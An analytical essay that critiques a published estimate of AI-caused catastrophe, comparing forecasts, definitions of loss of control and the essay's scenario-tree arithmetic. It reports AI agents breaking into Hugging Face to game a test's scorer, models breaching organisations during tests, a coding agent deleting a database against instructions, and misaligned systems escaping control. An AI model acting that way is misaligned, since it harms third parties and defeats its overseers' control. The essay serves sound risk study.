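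Experts predict later dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. To count as AGI under the institute's strict standard, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. For someone with those timelines, dividing by 65% is still sensible.

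The Metaculus figures are still uncertain. In August 2025 the middle half of forecasters ranged from 10% to 60% on the population question and from 13% to 54% on AI's share. A forecaster at the low end of both ranges would put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at about 1%, and one at the high end of both would put it at 32%. Different people answered the two questions, so the product may not match any one person's view. The result also depends on whether one uses medians or means. In the earlier pair of forecasts, the medians multiply to 10.5% and the means to 14.5%.

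### Other forecasts of the same event

The Forecasting Research Institute put almost the same question to a more select group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions about politics and economics, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. They made forecasts, debated them in teams, revised them and explained their reasoning, with prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the 88 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of 2.13% that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median among the 30 AI experts was 12%.

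These figures are not conditional on AGI arriving, so they are comparable to the essay's 17%, not its 26%. The tournament also covered catastrophe from any cause, for which *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 9% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. AI therefore accounts for about a quarter of the superforecasters' total, similar to its share on Metaculus today. For the experts, the share is about 60%, though this compares AI specialists' estimate for AI with an estimate for all causes from experts in every field.

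After the tournament, the institute asked participants to estimate only the risk of extinction, supposing that AGI had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters' median more than quadrupled and the experts' median tripled. If estimates for catastrophe rose by the same multiples, the first factor would be about 9% for superforecasters and 36% for experts, respectively below and above the essay's figure.

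Putera and his co-authors divided by 65%, which multiplied the probability by only about 1.5. The superforecasters' much larger jump makes sense if they thought AGI by 2070 was unlikely. Conditioning on an event can multiply a probability by at most one over the probability of that event, so someone whose estimate quadruples must have given AGI by 2070 at most a 25% chance. Group medians needn't follow this rule exactly. The essay combined a risk forecast from Metaculus users with a timeline from Cotra's model, which is safe only if the Metaculus users shared that timeline, and nobody asked them whether they did.

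The institute's newer panel largely avoids this problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 the institute asked panellists to imagine a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2% probability in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

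AGI by 2070 is a looser condition than rapid progress by 2030. Rapid progress leaves the least time to prepare and the most years in which something can go wrong, so 10% is probably too high for AGI by 2070. The 2% figure is probably too low, because it includes scenarios in which progress is slow and AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. On these experts' views, the first factor should lie between the two.

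The 23% figure for the rapid world in the panel's first results came from a question that asked experts to predict how the panel itself would later classify events. That is different from asking how probable rapid progress is, so the figure is not a suitable weight for combining the two worlds into one forecast. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error of treating the two questions as the same, and the institute corrected its text.

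Another advantage of the panel over Metaculus is that the same people estimated both the risk from AI and the risk from all causes, so the institute could calculate AI's share for each person. The median share was 67% in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. Their written reasons show that specialists struggle with attribution too. Those who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated war and disease as substantial risks in their own right.

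Many published figures for "AI catastrophe" are much higher because they use a lower threshold. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody acted to reduce them over five years. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. A million deaths is one eight-hundredth of the essay's threshold. Estimates also varied with the threshold within the institute's panel. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, but only 5% to one that kills a tenth of humanity by then, even with rapid progress.

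### A disagreement that survived eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could close a gap like the one between 2.13% and 12%, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would settle their differences. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

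The sceptics initially put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 0.10%, and the worried group put it at 25%. They finished at 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and the collapse of civilisation, so anyone who puts its probability at 20% must put the probability of a mass-death catastrophe at about 20% or more. The institute also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics.

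The sceptics and the worried group gave similar probabilities, 90% and 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability, to get the risk given such AI, therefore barely changes the estimate. The groups disagreed about what would happen once such AI existed, which is what the first factor is meant to measure.

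Part of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major population decline or very low well-being, the worried group gave a probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. A first factor that stops at 2100 shows more disagreement than this broader, longer-term question does.

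The participants also looked for questions whose answers would arrive before 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

The worried group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did. One commenter on the study suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because history contains no examples of what they predict. Another accepted this explanation but still sided with the sceptics, reasoning that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably wrong too. This is a reason to give the superforecasters considerable weight, but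 their records come from questions where the recent past was a good guide, and AGI may not be such a question.

### Starting from past cases

Another approach is to find a reference class, a set of past events that resemble the one in question, and count how often they ended badly. Forecasters often start from such a frequency and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several reference classes for superhuman AGI and records how often the events caused extinction and what share of available resources a newcomer took over.

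He gave most weight to the class of arrivals of a much more intelligent species. About half of the species of very large animals died out after humans spread across the world, which suggests a probability of 50%. But the same facts give much lower estimates if the class is broader. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and the other seven have apparently caused no extinctions, so the average for great apes is about 6%. For primates, of which there are about 450 species, it is about 0.1%.

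Past inventions give another class. People have feared many technologies and none has wiped out humanity, but a record without failures doesn't prove that the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard neutral assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which treats one extinction and one survival as worth half a case each. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate is:

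0.5 / (n + 1)

The probability depends on how many inventions someone considers threatening. It is 5% with nine and 0.5% with 99. Freitas-Groff's own estimates for this class range from 0.6% to 6.3%.

His overall range for the probability of extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Even the average is uncertain. The arithmetic mean across the classes is nearly 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives less weight to the largest values, is about 0.03%. His averages for the share of human resources that AGI would control are 16% to 26%.

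Neither measure matches the first factor. Extinction is a much higher bar than the death of a tenth of humanity, and AI could take over a large share of resources without killing anyone. The extinction figures can still serve as a rough minimum, since every extinction within five years is also a catastrophe. Critics complain that each side can pick whichever reference class suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that their choices at least reveal what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. For example, to reach a very high estimate of extinction, a person must rely on the comparison with humans and large animals and leave out the other apes.

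### How much weight a forecast for 2100 can bear

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of AI doom at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that anyone who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Putera and his co-authors said they did not know how Metaculus users had reached their forecasts. They also noted that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had used the same framework but reached estimates that differed by a factor of about a million.

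The main difficulty is that nobody can check the answers in time to learn from them. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, but few of today's users will be alive in 2100 to receive them. One user joked that the best strategy on such questions is to forecast the lowest possible risk, because if the worst happens nobody will care about the score. This reasoning is weaker for a 10% fall in population, which most people would survive, but even then the points probably give users little reason to forecast carefully.

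The 2022 tournament tried to address this problem with reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the institute rewarded those whose predictions were closest. The best fifth of the superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.82% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.13% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of the AI experts gave 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

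That could be a reason to favour low numbers, but the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Hadshar mentions some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions, but says nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones. The experts may also have been biased, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common.

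The tournament's forecasts are also dated, since participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2026 panel is far more current and states its conditions more clearly, which makes it the best single source for the first factor. However, its medians don't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each of them is. Across all the questions in the panel's early surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

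On this evidence, a first factor of about 10% is easier to defend than 26%. The updated Metaculus calculation gives 9% to 13%, and the panel's experts give 10% for a world of rapid progress. Their agreement should not inspire much confidence, because both groups follow the same news and have read many of the same arguments. The worried participants in the 2023 study would consider 10% far too low, and the sceptics would consider it too high, perhaps by a factor of ten. If the other two factors stay the same, lowering the first from 26% to 10% reduces the essay's answer to the contest question from about 6% to about 2%.

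## What counts as loss of control

Two people can agree about how every possible catastrophe would unfold and still give different values for the second factor, the loss-of-control share, because they disagree about which catastrophes count as a loss of control.

### The essay's two lists

In *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a single action by an AI agent is enough for loss of control, if humans were unable to limit it to an acceptable level, steer away from it or stop it. Putera and his co-authors then sort the dangers of AI into two lists. The loss-of-control list has three main entries:

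- misaligned AGI that seeks power, as in Nick Bostrom's scenario of a single system that escapes its makers;
- misaligned AGI that need not seek power, as in "Production Web", a story by the researcher Andrew Critch in which automated companies keep expanding production and nobody can stop them;
- rapid, unintended escalation between armed forces that have automated their decisions.

The other, longer list includes engineered pandemics, full-scale nuclear war, deliberate arms build-ups and AI-driven propaganda, as well as totalitarianism, lock-in and value erosion. Its heading describes these as involving "malintent or misuse of an AI system controlled by humanity".

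Misalignment and loss of control are separate in this scheme. People may still be able to restrain a misaligned system, and the essay assumes that they would then have some way to limit the damage. People could also lose control of a system that has no objectives that conflict with theirs, for example through a malfunction.

### Placements open to dispute

Value erosion is the oddest entry on the second list. The essay describes it as competitive and evolutionary pressures "overwhelming humanity's ability to steer the future", which is close to a definition of losing control, and it requires no malice or misuse. Production Web is on the other list, yet it has much the same cause, since its companies automate to keep up with their rivals. One could defend the split because Production Web has identifiable AI systems that people fail to stop, whereas value erosion is a drift of the whole society,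 but that defence depends heavily on how a writer chose to describe the same process.

Accidents are also hard to classify. The essay counts the accidental escape of a laboratory-designed pathogen among the catastrophes without loss of control. Nobody in that case intends harm, and it is debatable whether anyone has misused the AI. The calculation is unaffected, because it treats the second list as "everything else", but the list's heading is too narrow to cover such accidents.

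Automated armed forces are hard to classify because the AI systems may be fully obedient. Suppose two countries let AI systems decide when to retaliate, and a border incident becomes a war within minutes even though each system follows its orders exactly. The essay counts this as loss of control because nobody could intervene in time. Someone who thinks the term requires a disobedient machine would call it reckless delegation. Safety engineers would agree with the essay. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply an engineering method in which control has failed once a system leaves its safe limits. They stress that this can happen while every AI in the system operates exactly as its developers trained it.

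Nuclear war and pandemics can't be assigned to a list by name alone, because they are outcomes, while most entries on the loss-of-control list are causes. A misaligned system, for example, could start a nuclear war or release a plague.

Whether totalitarianism counts as loss of control depends on whose control is meant. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They treat it as a matter of degree that varies with who holds it and at what level. A dictator whose AI systems obey him has more control than any previous ruler, while his subjects have almost none. The essay's definition refers to "humans" without saying which ones, so its placement of totalitarianism makes sense only if control by one person is enough to count as human control. Definitions that specify whose control matters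 can also give strange results. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Taken literally, that would include a stolen model that reliably obeys the thieves.

### Three other definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly than the essay does. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The Report considers three conditions for this: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. According to the Report, the propensity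 might come from a person who deliberately designs or instructs a system to escape control. The definition leaves out what the Report calls passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition on the grounds that it restricts the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The definition doesn't quite do that, because it is based on how hard it is to regain control and doesn't mention harm. A program that copied itself onto millions of computers and did nothing but waste electricity might be impossible to remove, but it would kill nobody.

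The European Union's definition is broader. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* uses the term for the danger that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct" a model, change it or turn it off. Losing any one of these abilities seems to be enough, and the wording doesn't require the loss to last. The chapter lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation as separate risks.

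Many incidents could count as a failure to "reliably direct" an AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, points out that a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails technically qualifies. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) give the example of a coding system that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. They argue that the Code can't be meant to cover such cases, because it deals with systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

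Stix and colleagues grade events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" covers limited harm that people can easily contain, such as the deleted database, and they do not count it as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can eventually contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The line between Deviation and Bounded is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, the highest threshold that the US government used in 2011 to define a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

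Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see how other writers use the term "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They graded eight of the 12 as Bounded and four as Strict. Two of the Bounded scenarios were engineered pandemics and one was a large war, which are the best-known disasters on the essay's second list. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so grading on two scales is less informative than it appears. Requiring an estimate also favours disasters with an obvious price over slow losses of influence, and they left human disempowerment out of the study because they considered it too uncertain.

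The second factor depends on which causes each definition allows. The $1.4 billion line does not affect it, because any event that kills a tenth of humanity is far above that line. The table applies the four definitions to five catastrophes, each deadly enough to meet the essay's threshold.

| Catastrophe | 2023 essay | 2026 Report | EU Code | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seizes power and resists removal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
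| Someone orders an AI to escape all human control, and it does | Yes, as a mixed case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated companies use up what people need to live, and nobody can stop them | Yes | No, if the loss is passive | Doubtful, since people might still be able to shut down each model | Probably |
| Two obedient military systems escalate a war before anyone can intervene | Yes | Probably not, since neither undermines oversight | Yes, if commanders could not redirect them | Yes |
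| Terrorists use an obedient AI to design a plague | No | No | No, it comes under weapons | No |

The definitions give the same result for catastrophes caused by terrorists or by AI systems working against their overseers, but different results for those in which nobody intends harm and no AI system works against its overseers. For anyone who expects most AI-related catastrophes to be of this last kind, the value of the second factor depends largely on the choice of definition.

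The Report's definition also makes difficulty of recovery part of loss of control. Excluding cases in which people could easily regain control lowers the second factor and raises the third, because the remaining cases are harder to recover from. If all the excluded cases are recoverable, the product stays the same. It would be a mistake, however, to multiply a second factor estimated under the Report's definition by a third estimated under the essay's. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft has departed from its intended flight path, whether or not the pilot recovers. The essay's definition also leaves recovery out, so it better fits a formula that has a separate factor for recovery.

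### When causes mix

Disasters rarely have one cause. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive pressure as ways an AI disaster can begin, and note that these can interact. Stix and colleagues had to group their scenarios by outcome because most had several causes, often with one setting off another, and they could not consistently separate these causes.

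Putera and his co-authors assign every mixed case to loss of control. Their example is a power-seeking AGI that corrupts public information and so causes a nuclear war. The rule is reasonable when the AI starts the chain of events, but it also applies when people do.

In a hypothetical war, two countries fight over a shipping strait and would kill 20 million people on their own. One of them has handed its air campaign to a misaligned AI system. When the governments agree to a ceasefire, the system continues and widens its attacks, and its operators can't shut it down. The war kills 900 million people, more than a tenth of humanity.

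One way to classify the war is by its first cause: people started it, so it would count as a catastrophe without loss of control. This rule is simple, but the answer depends on how far back one looks. Developers trained the misaligned system years before the fighting began, and perhaps they cut corners because a rival company was ahead.

Another way is to look for a necessary cause, something without which the catastrophe would not have happened. Without the loss of control, 20 million people would have died, which is not a catastrophe by the essay's definition, so loss of control was necessary. The human decision to fight was also necessary, because in peacetime the system would have had no air campaign to run. The same catastrophe therefore belongs in both categories. If the war alone would have killed 850 million people, loss of control would not be a necessary cause, even if it killed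 another 50 million. The essay's rule would still assign that case to loss of control.

Sharing the credit avoids an all-or-nothing answer, but there are different ways to share it. The AI system added 880 million of the 900 million deaths, which suggests a share of 98%. This is unfair to the AI system, so to speak, because those 880 million deaths also required a war. A method from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each cause adds over both possible orders. If the war comes first, it adds 20 million deaths and the loss of control adds 880 million. If the loss of control comes first, it adds none and the war adds all 900 million. The averages, in millions, are:

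War: (20 + 900) / 2 = 460

Loss of control: (880 + 0) / 2 = 440

Loss of control then gets 440 out of 900, or 49%.

These rules can change the second factor substantially. Suppose there are ten equally probable catastrophes. Loss of control alone causes three, people alone cause five, and two are like the war over the strait.

| Rule | How it classifies the war | Loss of control | Everything else |
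|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | Without loss of control | 30% | 70% |
| Necessary cause | Both | 50% | 70% |
| Shared credit (Shapley value) | 49% loss of control | 40% | 60% |
| The essay's rule | Loss of control | 50% | 50% |

The necessary-cause rule is the most useful for the second factor. It gives the proportion of catastrophes that would not have happened if humans had kept control, and it makes L an event that either occurred or didn't, as the chain rule requires. Shared credit gives each catastrophe a weight instead, so the third factor would need the same weights. Under the necessary-cause rule, however, the two percentages add up to 120%, because preventing either cause would have prevented the two mixed catastrophes. Subtracting the loss-of-control share from 100% would therefore underestimate what preventing wars and plagues could achieve.

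It is natural to do that subtraction with the essay's figures. Putera and his co-authors count every mixed case as loss of control, so the other category leaves out some catastrophes that work on nuclear war or pandemics could have prevented. This rule weakens the case for their own recommendation, and they deserve some credit for not choosing the rule that would have strengthened it.

### Two incidents from 2026

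In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, which about 1,200 agents used between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a broad effort to trick the program that scored the test. OpenAI had first given a narrower explanation, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were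 probably responsible and then moved to contain them.

This was loss of control under the essay's definition if people who haven't noticed an action count as "unable" to stop it, which seems the natural reading. OpenAI could contain the agents once it knew about them, but it didn't know until the attack was over. The break-in also fits the EU Code's wording, since OpenAI couldn't reliably direct its models that week. But the Code defines a kind of risk and sets conditions on the scale of the impact, so the break-in is better seen as evidence that the risk exists than as an example of the full systemic harm.

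Under the 2026 Report's definition, the break-in was not loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. The Report's description of what AI agents can do has become outdated sooner than its definition. In February it described them as unable to sustain the autonomous operation that loss of control would require, but five months later a large group of them kept up a joint effort for days. Stix and colleagues would class the break-in as a Deviation unless the damage reached about $1.4 billion, which is unlikely for a short attack on one company.

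The incident was nowhere near a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the damage was to computer systems. OpenAI could still shut the agents down. In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI lost control at a low level, over what particular agents were doing, but kept it at a higher level.

Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests, some as far back as April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the tests were misconfigured. The definitions apply to this incident much as they do to the Hugging Face one. The models took harmful actions that their testers failed to limit, so the incident fits the essay's wording and a broad reading of the Code. Anthropic could stop the tests, so the incident doesn't meet the Report's definition, and with only three organisations affected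 it was almost certainly a Deviation. It wasn't a catastrophe, for the same reasons.

The cause is harder to classify. If the human error in setting up the tests came first, then people caused the breaches under the first-cause rule. If either correct settings or better behaviour by the models would have prevented the breaches, then the human error and the models' behaviour were both necessary causes. The classification therefore depends on the rule used, even for an incident this small and with the developer's own records available.

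The second factor covers only catastrophes, so it excludes incidents like these. They matter more to someone who factors the risk in the other order, starting with how often humans lose control. Humans have already lost control of AI systems several times by the essay's definition, without any deaths, so the chance of catastrophe per loss looks small. Under the Report's definition, humans have never lost control, so there are no past cases from which to estimate that chance.

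## Estimating how many catastrophes loss of control would cause

Putera and his co-authors put the second factor at 35%. They assign every mixed case to loss of control, so the other 65% covers only catastrophes in which humans never lose control of an AI system.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* reaches this figure by using a scenario tree to divide the possible catastrophes into groups and estimating each group's share. Putera and his co-authors adapted the tree from Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin's classification of AI takeovers, dropping the assumptions that AI is misaligned and takes over because they also wanted to cover wars and plagues that people start.

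### Sixteen kinds of catastrophic future

The tree has four stages with two branches each, which makes 16 end points, or leaves.

The first stage is intense competition, which the essay defines as AI companies or countries spending more than a year trying to win at all costs. It gives this a probability of 60%, citing the small gap between the leading AI model and the runner-up (a median of seven to nine months), ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months, and the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. Putera and his co-authors were very unsure whether companies would compete this intensely, but thought it more likely than not that countries would. They said they would be more confident if the American and Chinese governments each spent over 1% of GDP on AI in a single year.

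The next variable is how quickly AI progresses from AGI to a system so far ahead that nothing can defeat it. Fast progress has a probability of 50% if competition is intense and 30% if it is mild.

The third stage is whether the world ends up with one leading system or several. The essay treats this as a race in which several systems emerge if the runner-up reaches AGI before the leader becomes unbeatable. Otherwise, the leader can stop its rivals from ever reaching AGI. A single system is therefore more likely when progress is fast and competition is mild. The essay's estimates of its probability range from 30%, with intense competition and slow progress, to 75%, with mild competition and fast progress.

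The last stage is alignment. An AI is aligned, in the essay's sense, if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it misunderstands the instructions or does the job badly. The probability of misalignment ranges from 50% with mild competition, slow progress and one system to 80% with intense competition, fast progress and several systems.

The chain rule gives the probability of each leaf. For intense competition, fast progress, one leading system and misaligned AI, it is:

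0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.126, or 12.6%

The table does the same for all 16 leaves. Each row covers two of them, one with misaligned AI and one with aligned AI.

| Competition | Progress | Leading systems | Probability of the row | Chance of misalignment | Misaligned leaf | Aligned leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Fast | One | 18% | 70% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Intense | Fast | Several | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
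| Intense | Slow | One | 9% | 60% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Intense | Slow | Several | 21% | 65% | 13.65% | 7.35% |
| Mild | Fast | One | 9% | 65% | 5.85% | 3.15% |
| Mild | Fast | Several | 3% | 70% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Mild | Slow | One | 14% | 50% | 7% | 7% |
| Mild | Slow | Several | 14% | 55% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| All | | | 100% | 64% | 63.9% | 36.1% |

### Two totals that don't match the branches

The essay prints its own totals for each stage, and two of them are wrong. It gives fast progress 40%, but the branches imply:

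0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

It gives a single leading system 54%, but the four rows with one system add up to 18 + 9 + 9 + 14 = 50%.

The printed figures match the unweighted averages of the branch probabilities. The average of 50% and 30% is 40%, and the average of 60%, 30%, 75% and 50% is just under 54%. These averages don't account for some branches being much more probable than others. For misaligned AI, the unweighted average happens to round to 64%, the same as the correct total.

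The tree is evenly split, so the essay's comment that it favours a single leading system is mistaken. This mistake shouldn't affect the 35%, which according to the essay comes from the probabilities of the leaves, not from these totals.

### Every branch assumes a catastrophe

A more serious problem is how to interpret the branch probabilities, which are all conditional on an AI-related catastrophe having happened. The 60% for intense competition is therefore the proportion of catastrophic futures in which competition was intense, not the probability that competition will be intense.

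The essay's evidence, such as the growth of ChatGPT and the gap between leading models, helps estimate how likely intense competition is in general, but not how likely it is in futures that end in catastrophe. These two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose competition is intense in 60 of 100 futures with AGI and mild in the other 40, and that catastrophe occurs in 30% of the futures with intense competition and 15% of those with mild competition. That makes 18 catastrophes with intense competition and 6 with mild competition, so competition is intense in 75% of the catastrophic futures, compared with 60% of all futures.

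Misaligned AI should also be more common among catastrophic futures than among futures in general if it makes catastrophe more probable, as the essay's approach suggests. Someone who believes that 64% of all futures with AGI contain misaligned AI, and that it triples the chance of catastrophe, should put 84% on the misaligned leaves. With the same tripling, 64% among catastrophic futures would mean only about 37% among all futures. Putera and his co-authors state clearly that their estimates are conditional on catastrophe, but their brief reasons for each branch (they think misalignment "somewhat likely" in several of them) read like forecasts made without that condition.

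### From the leaves to 35%

Each leaf then receives a loss-of-control share, the proportion of its catastrophes that loss of control would cause. The highest share, 70%, goes to the leaf with intense competition, fast progress, several systems and misaligned AI. The lowest, 1%, goes to the leaf with mild competition, slow progress and a single aligned system.

The overall share is the sum of each leaf's probability multiplied by its loss-of-control share. The leaf with the 70% share has a probability of 9.6%, so it contributes 6.7 percentage points. The leaf with the 1% share has a probability of 7%, so it contributes less than a tenth of a point. The contributions of all 16 leaves add up to 35%.

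The unweighted average of the 16 shares is only 29%. It counts a leaf with 0.9% of the catastrophes as much as one with 13.65%. Weighting raises the result because the misaligned leaves have the higher shares and hold 64% of the probability, although they make up only half of the leaves.

These two averages are enough to work out roughly what the essay assumes about misaligned and aligned AI. Let m be the average loss-of-control share with misaligned AI and a the average share with aligned AI, and suppose weighting makes little difference within each group. Then:

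(m + a) / 2 = 29%

0.64m + 0.36a = 35%

The solution is about 50% for m and 8% for a, give or take a few points for rounding. The essay's figures imply that loss of control causes about half of the catastrophes where AI is misaligned. It still causes a few where AI is aligned, such as wars that obedient military systems escalate.

### Is half too low for misaligned AI?

Misaligned AI can be present in 64% of catastrophes while loss of control causes 35%, because a misaligned system can exist without causing the catastrophe. For example, a country may have a misaligned AI system running its tax office and still be destroyed by a war that its generals chose to fight.

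The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 Report, points out that losing control needn't be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also notes that general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, through malicious use or because too much depends on a few systems.

The essay also defines misalignment broadly, covering an AI that cheats on a test as well as one that plots against humanity. If most misaligned systems are of the milder sort, it is easy to believe that something else would cause half of the catastrophes. Putera and his co-authors add that the conditions that make loss of control more likely, such as a desperate race between countries, also make wars and engineered plagues more likely, so they go no higher than 70% even in the worst leaf.

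Still, 50% looks low. Mixed cases count as loss of control, so the other half of the catastrophes would have to involve no loss of control at any point, even though AGI in these worlds is working against its operators' wishes.

That is hardest to accept when progress is fast. In the essay's example, the leading system goes from AGI to unbeatable dominance in less than a year, so terrorists and generals have little time to cause a catastrophe first. The misaligned leaves with fast progress account for 30% of the probability. Adding 20 percentage points to their loss-of-control shares would raise the overall figure from 35% to 41%.

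Correcting for the catastrophe condition moves the total in the same direction. If the misaligned leaves have a combined probability of 84% instead of 64%, and the average shares stay at 50% and 8%, the total becomes 43%.

The 70% ceiling matters more than either of these adjustments. Suppose every misaligned leaf had a share of 70%. The total would be:

0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 48%

The ceiling and the 64% together therefore almost guarantee the finding that most AI-related catastrophes would not involve loss of control. With a ceiling of 90%, the total could reach 60%. The essay defends its ceiling on recoverability by saying that its main conclusion would hold under more pessimistic figures, but it offers no such test for this ceiling.

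Its comparison with Joe Carlsmith's work shows what is at stake. Putera and his co-authors write that their total for all AI-related existential catastrophes, 11.7%, compares well with Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10%. But Carlsmith's figure covers misaligned power-seeking AI alone, for which the essay's model allows less than 5%. To get 10% from loss of control while keeping the essay's other two factors, the second factor would have to be 61%:

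0.10 / (0.26 × 0.63) ≈ 0.61

Carlsmith's estimate also does not specify a death toll, so part of the difference may come from permanent losses that the essay's forecasts did not include.

### What researchers said in 2020

Other people have estimated how the risk divides between causes, though nearly always for existential catastrophes alone. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent the questionnaire behind their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents were to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to give the probability of each of these scenarios:

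- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- several AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence;
- developments in AI lead to a war between humans that would not otherwise have been catastrophic;
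- someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war;
- something else happens.

The median for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median of respondents' totals for them was 50%. This is higher than the sum of the three medians, which is at most 37.5%, because different people favoured different scenarios. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less.

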